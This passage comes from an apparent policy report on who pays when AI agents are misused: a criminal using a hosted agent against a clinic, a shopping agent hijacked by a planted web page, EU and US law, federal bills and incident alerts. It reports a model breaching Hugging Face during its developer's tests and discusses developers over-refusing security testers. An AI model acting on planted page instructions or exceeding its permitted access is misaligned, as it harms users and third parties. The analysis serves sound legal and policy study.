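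Developers have too little reason to prevent misuse because other people bear much of the cost. Suppose a filter would cost a developer $3 million a year and prevent $10 million of losses to others. The filter is worth having, but if the developer bears only 10% of those losses, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, the filter saves it only $1 million. The developer gains financially from installing the filter only if it would otherwise bear more than 30% of the losses.

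Reputation puts uneven pressure on developers, because the public often learns about misuse only when the developer reports it. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds can get worse publicity than one that doesn't look. Customers mostly worry about agents being hijacked, because they would bear the loss. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to require their agent suppliers to accept terms on security, record-keeping, incident notices and liability, but nobody negotiates such terms on behalf of third parties whose servers criminals attack with agents.

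Insurance could help by turning a small chance of a huge court judgment into a yearly premium, with a discount for good safeguards. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are very few confirmed losses from hijacked agents. That leaves lawsuits and regulation to give developers a reason to build those safeguards.

### A criminal using a hosted agent

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial agent to break into a clinic's server and copy the patient records. The criminal is clearly criminally liable, because breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool they use. They also owe the clinic compensation, but the clinic may never identify them, so it has good reason to sue the agent's developer.

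The developer's liability to the clinic is much less clear. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The clinic would then have to show that the developer was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has yet agreed on what reasonable care requires.

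Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. This inference helps the clinic less, because a determined attacker may get past good safeguards, so a successful attack doesn't show that the developer was careless.

Treating the agent as the developer's employee doesn't solve the problem either. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's actions only when the employee has committed a legal wrong, and it is doubtful that software can commit one. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from avoiding liability by blaming the AI's autonomy, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about such laws. Defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable. Developers who have published reports of criminals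 using their agents for extortion would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

American courts have also begun to consider whether AI is a product, a classification that could make strict liability more likely. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how a court let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The ruling did not establish that the company was liable.

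The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive treats developers of software and AI systems as manufacturers, so they are strictly liable for defects. In some circumstances, courts will presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

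The clinic would still get little from the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. A patient could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but would have to argue that an agent is defective if a criminal can misuse it. No court has had a chance to consider that argument under the new rules.

### A shopping agent hijacked by a web page

If a web page gets someone's shopping agent to buy a $200 gift card and send away the code, the dishonest shop owes the money back. The shop may be anonymous or abroad, so the user will probably go to the bank first. In the United States, the outcome depends on how the agent paid. The table follows Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide:

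| How the agent paid | American rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | Giving an agent the credentials generally authorises its payments, even unwanted ones | The user |
| Credit card | The agent may have "apparent" authority, but the user can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
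| Wire transfer or business payment | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The user |

The right to dispute a credit card purchase may not help if an honest retailer sold the gift card and the code worked, because the buyer received what they ordered.

Goodwin calls the law between users and banks "largely settled", but Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that purchases by agents could increase their liability dramatically. A user whose agent is hijacked can reasonably argue that they authorised the agent, not the stranger who steered it. If the bank has to treat the payment as unauthorised, the law usually caps the user's loss at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025).

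Goodwin considers the law on disputes between a user and the agent's provider unsettled. It expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A user who had set a $60 limit would have a strong complaint if the provider's software let a $200 purchase through. The complaint would be weaker if the user had asked for "a good kettle" and got an overpriced one.

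Fraud and risk managers disagree on who should pay. In a survey reported by Digital Transactions, 39% chose the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. These are opinions about fairness and don't predict what a court would decide.

European law has a similar gap. The new product liability directive excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover the gift card. British banks reimburse many people who are tricked into making a payment, but Coyle (2026) points out in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that these rules assume a human was deceived. When someone deceives an agent instead, the payment may still count as authorised even though the user never judged it.

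The EU has agreed new payment rules that move more of the cost of fraud to companies. Banks with inadequate fraud prevention will have to reimburse victims of some scams. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will owe money to those banks, according to the law firm Linklaters. That could give platforms a reason to remove pages with planted instructions, though the rules don't obviously cover a fraud that only an agent fell for. According to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), the rules should apply about 21 months after publication. A parliamentary committee approved the text in May 2026, so on that schedule they can't take effect before 2028.

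More generous refunds would also invite dishonest claims. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how someone could have an agent make a risky deal and then disown it if it goes badly. Goodwin warns merchants about customers who dislike what an agent chose and claim that the purchase never arrived as agreed. Records of the user's original request would help honest users and merchants.

### Duties already in force

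The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

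Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Act covers deliberate misuse, but only on a scale that could affect the public or the European market. A model that lets attackers break into hundreds of companies might qualify. The rules don't require a developer to compensate a shopper whose agent bought the wrong thing.

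California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million for a breach. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

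Hardly any of the misuse documented in 2025 and 2026 comes close to this threshold. If all 17 organisations in the Claude Code extortion case had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. The definition also includes a cyberattack by a model only if nobody meaningfully supervised it, so it probably excludes the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which people approved each break-in.

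### The federal bills

Congress has passed no general law on these questions, but its members proposed many bills in the second half of 2026. Several of the bills were responses to the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during the company's own tests. A law designed to prevent another such accident may do little to stop customers who intend harm.

| Proposal | What it would do | Does it cover deliberate misuse? |
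|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking | Yes |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Possibly, depending on the final text |
| AI AGENT Act | Require shopping agents to protect users' data and follow their instructions | It addresses security but doesn't say who pays after a hijack |
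| FRONTIER Act | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty to prevent catastrophic harm and let the government block a model | Catastrophic risks only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the government pause or shut down dangerous systems | Serious threats only |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency publish standards for securing agents | Indirectly |

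The Hawley–Murphy bill, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced together (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), would change developers' incentives most directly. Senators argue that making both makers and users liable would give companies more reason to combat attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) would help people like the fitness customer who lost a booking and had no contract with the agent's developer.

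Another Senate proposal would cover financial harm, which the European directive does not. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that developers would face both negligence and strict liability claims, and that companies couldn't use contract terms to avoid them. Someone who intentionally misused an AI system would also count as a developer. A victim could collect the full amount from either the company or the person who misused its system, so a company with money might have to pay the share of a criminal who can't be found.

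The bills with the most prominent backers focus on catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate leaders of both parties were negotiating a bill that would also override state AI laws. Ted Cruz, one of those leaders, said he was working on biological and nuclear threats. The House's FRONTIER Act would likewise replace differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress overrode state liability law without replacing it, victims of ordinary misuse could have weaker claims than they do now.

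None of these proposals had become law by early December. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats, who won both houses in November, are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)).

### Why few attackers expect punishment

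In the documented intrusions, attackers have usually had their accounts closed rather than been arrested. Many worked from countries where their victims' police have no power. Russia and China don't extradite their own citizens, and a government is unlikely to prosecute hackers who work for it. Even where a government is willing to help, police may need months to get records from abroad, and tracing a stolen API key leads them first to its innocent owner.

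A low chance of arrest makes long sentences less useful. In the earlier invented example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100,000 punishment raised the agent's break-even value from $500 to $1,500. If working from abroad makes punishment ten times less likely, the break-even value is only $600, and doubling the punishment raises it to $700.

Lawmakers want to make developers responsible partly because a company with offices and bank accounts in California can't disappear the way an anonymous attacker can, so a court can enforce an order against it. Whether it is fair to hold the developer responsible depends on how much of the harm it could have prevented.

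### Sharing reports and alerts

Threat reports help defenders, but attackers can also learn from them which methods worked and what got people caught. Defenders probably benefit more, because most published cases relied on weaknesses attackers already knew about. Companies can reduce the risk by publishing what happened and giving sensitive technical details only to those who need them.

Potential victims need a fast warning more than a thorough public account. The group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies to get their keys did so over about four days, reusing one approach with small changes. An alert after the first day could have helped many of the companies attacked later. A report filed at SB 53's 15-day deadline would have come too late for all of them, even if the law had covered the theft.

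The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, supports faster sharing in principle. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems "essential", but the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also promise ways to shut down models within their control, and outside evaluation "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA said the document is too weak (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It sets no deadline for an alert and no penalty for failing to send one.

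The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries and ten companies, and says others can still join. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or the Chinese developers whose open-weight models some attackers prefer.

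Companies mostly report on themselves, and faster alerts wouldn't change that. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep forensic records, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. Investigators could then check a company's account against its logs. This would help them judge disputed claims better than another voluntary report would, but the records would contain private data and details of unfixed flaws.

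### The case against heavier duties

Developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. A developer that refuses to help a security tester loses some subscription revenue, while the clinic that goes untested may lose its patient records. A law that makes developers liable for attacks but gives them no credit for attacks prevented would push them to refuse too much. Much of the harm would fall on security researchers, because a filter for rare attacks mostly blocks harmless requests.

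A negligence rule reduces this problem, because a developer that has taken reasonable care can serve testers without paying for every misuse. Calo thinks such a rule can still lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The rule works poorly until courts or regulators define reasonable care, which is one argument for published standards.

The burden on small developers depends on the kind of law. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies of that size or to models that used $100 million of computing power, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. Liability usually has no such threshold, and a large company can survive a few expensive lawsuits that would close a start-up even if it won.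 The burden on small developers is therefore a stronger objection to broad strict liability than to safety laws for the largest developers.

Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers can't stop others from removing the safeguards. If developers were liable for all the harm people later did with their models, many would stop releasing them, and defenders would lose tools they can run privately. Foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts might continue anyway. The Paris Call acknowledges both the danger of removing safeguards and the value of open models, but doesn't say who should pay for the harm. Axios raises the question of who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in someone else's cloud.

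Making developers pay for all the harm could also give other people less reason to be careful. JadePuffer, for example, relied on old weaknesses that the server's owner could have fixed. Courts can address this by awarding careless victims less compensation. A technology industry group made a related complaint about the EU's payment rules, arguing that making platforms pay for fraud favours banks and telecoms companies (Finextra). The group has an interest in limiting what platforms pay, but banks and telecoms companies can also stop some frauds that platforms can't.

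Liability may discourage the disclosures that defenders need, since a published threat report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an alternative, giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and openness. Full immunity would leave victims uncompensated and make safeguards less valuable to developers. A narrower protection could cover only information sharing, so that victims could still sue over an attack but couldn't use the developer's timely warning as proof of fault. Congress already has a model for this in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats. A House draft from June would extend the act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
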